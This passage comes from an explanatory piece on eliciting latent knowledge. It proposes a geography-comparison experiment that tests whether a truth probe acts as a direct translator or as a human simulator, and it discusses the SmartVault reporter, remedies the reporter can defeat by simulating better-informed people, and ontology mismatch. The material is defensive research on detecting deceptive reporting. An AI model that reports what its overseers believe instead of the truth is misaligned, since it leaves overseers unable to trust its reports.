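Comparisons like the one with Edmonton would reproduce the problem more closely. Researchers could generate thousands of them from map coordinates, keep the ones the model can work out when it reasons step by step, and ask people to judge them without a map. They would train a probe only on comparisons that people get right and test it on the ones people get wrong. The truth and the human answer would be identical in training, as they are for the SmartVault's reporter, but opposite in the test. A direct translator would therefore have a test AUC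 near 1, and a human simulator would have one near 0. Corpus frequency would not be a factor in training or in the test.

If the probe failed, researchers could also train it on the hard comparisons, with labels from the map. This would rule out a probe that tracks what most people think, but not one that tracks what a geographer would say. Christiano and colleagues find the same weakness in several similar remedies, such as taking labels from the person who planned the tampering or from people with AI assistants. In each case, a reporter could pass the improved training by simulating the better-informed person.

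North and south are also concepts that people and models share. But a powerful model might make its predictions with concepts that match nothing in human thinking. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues set it aside by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't clear that a question such as "Is the diamond safe?" would correspond to a single thing inside the model that a probe could find.
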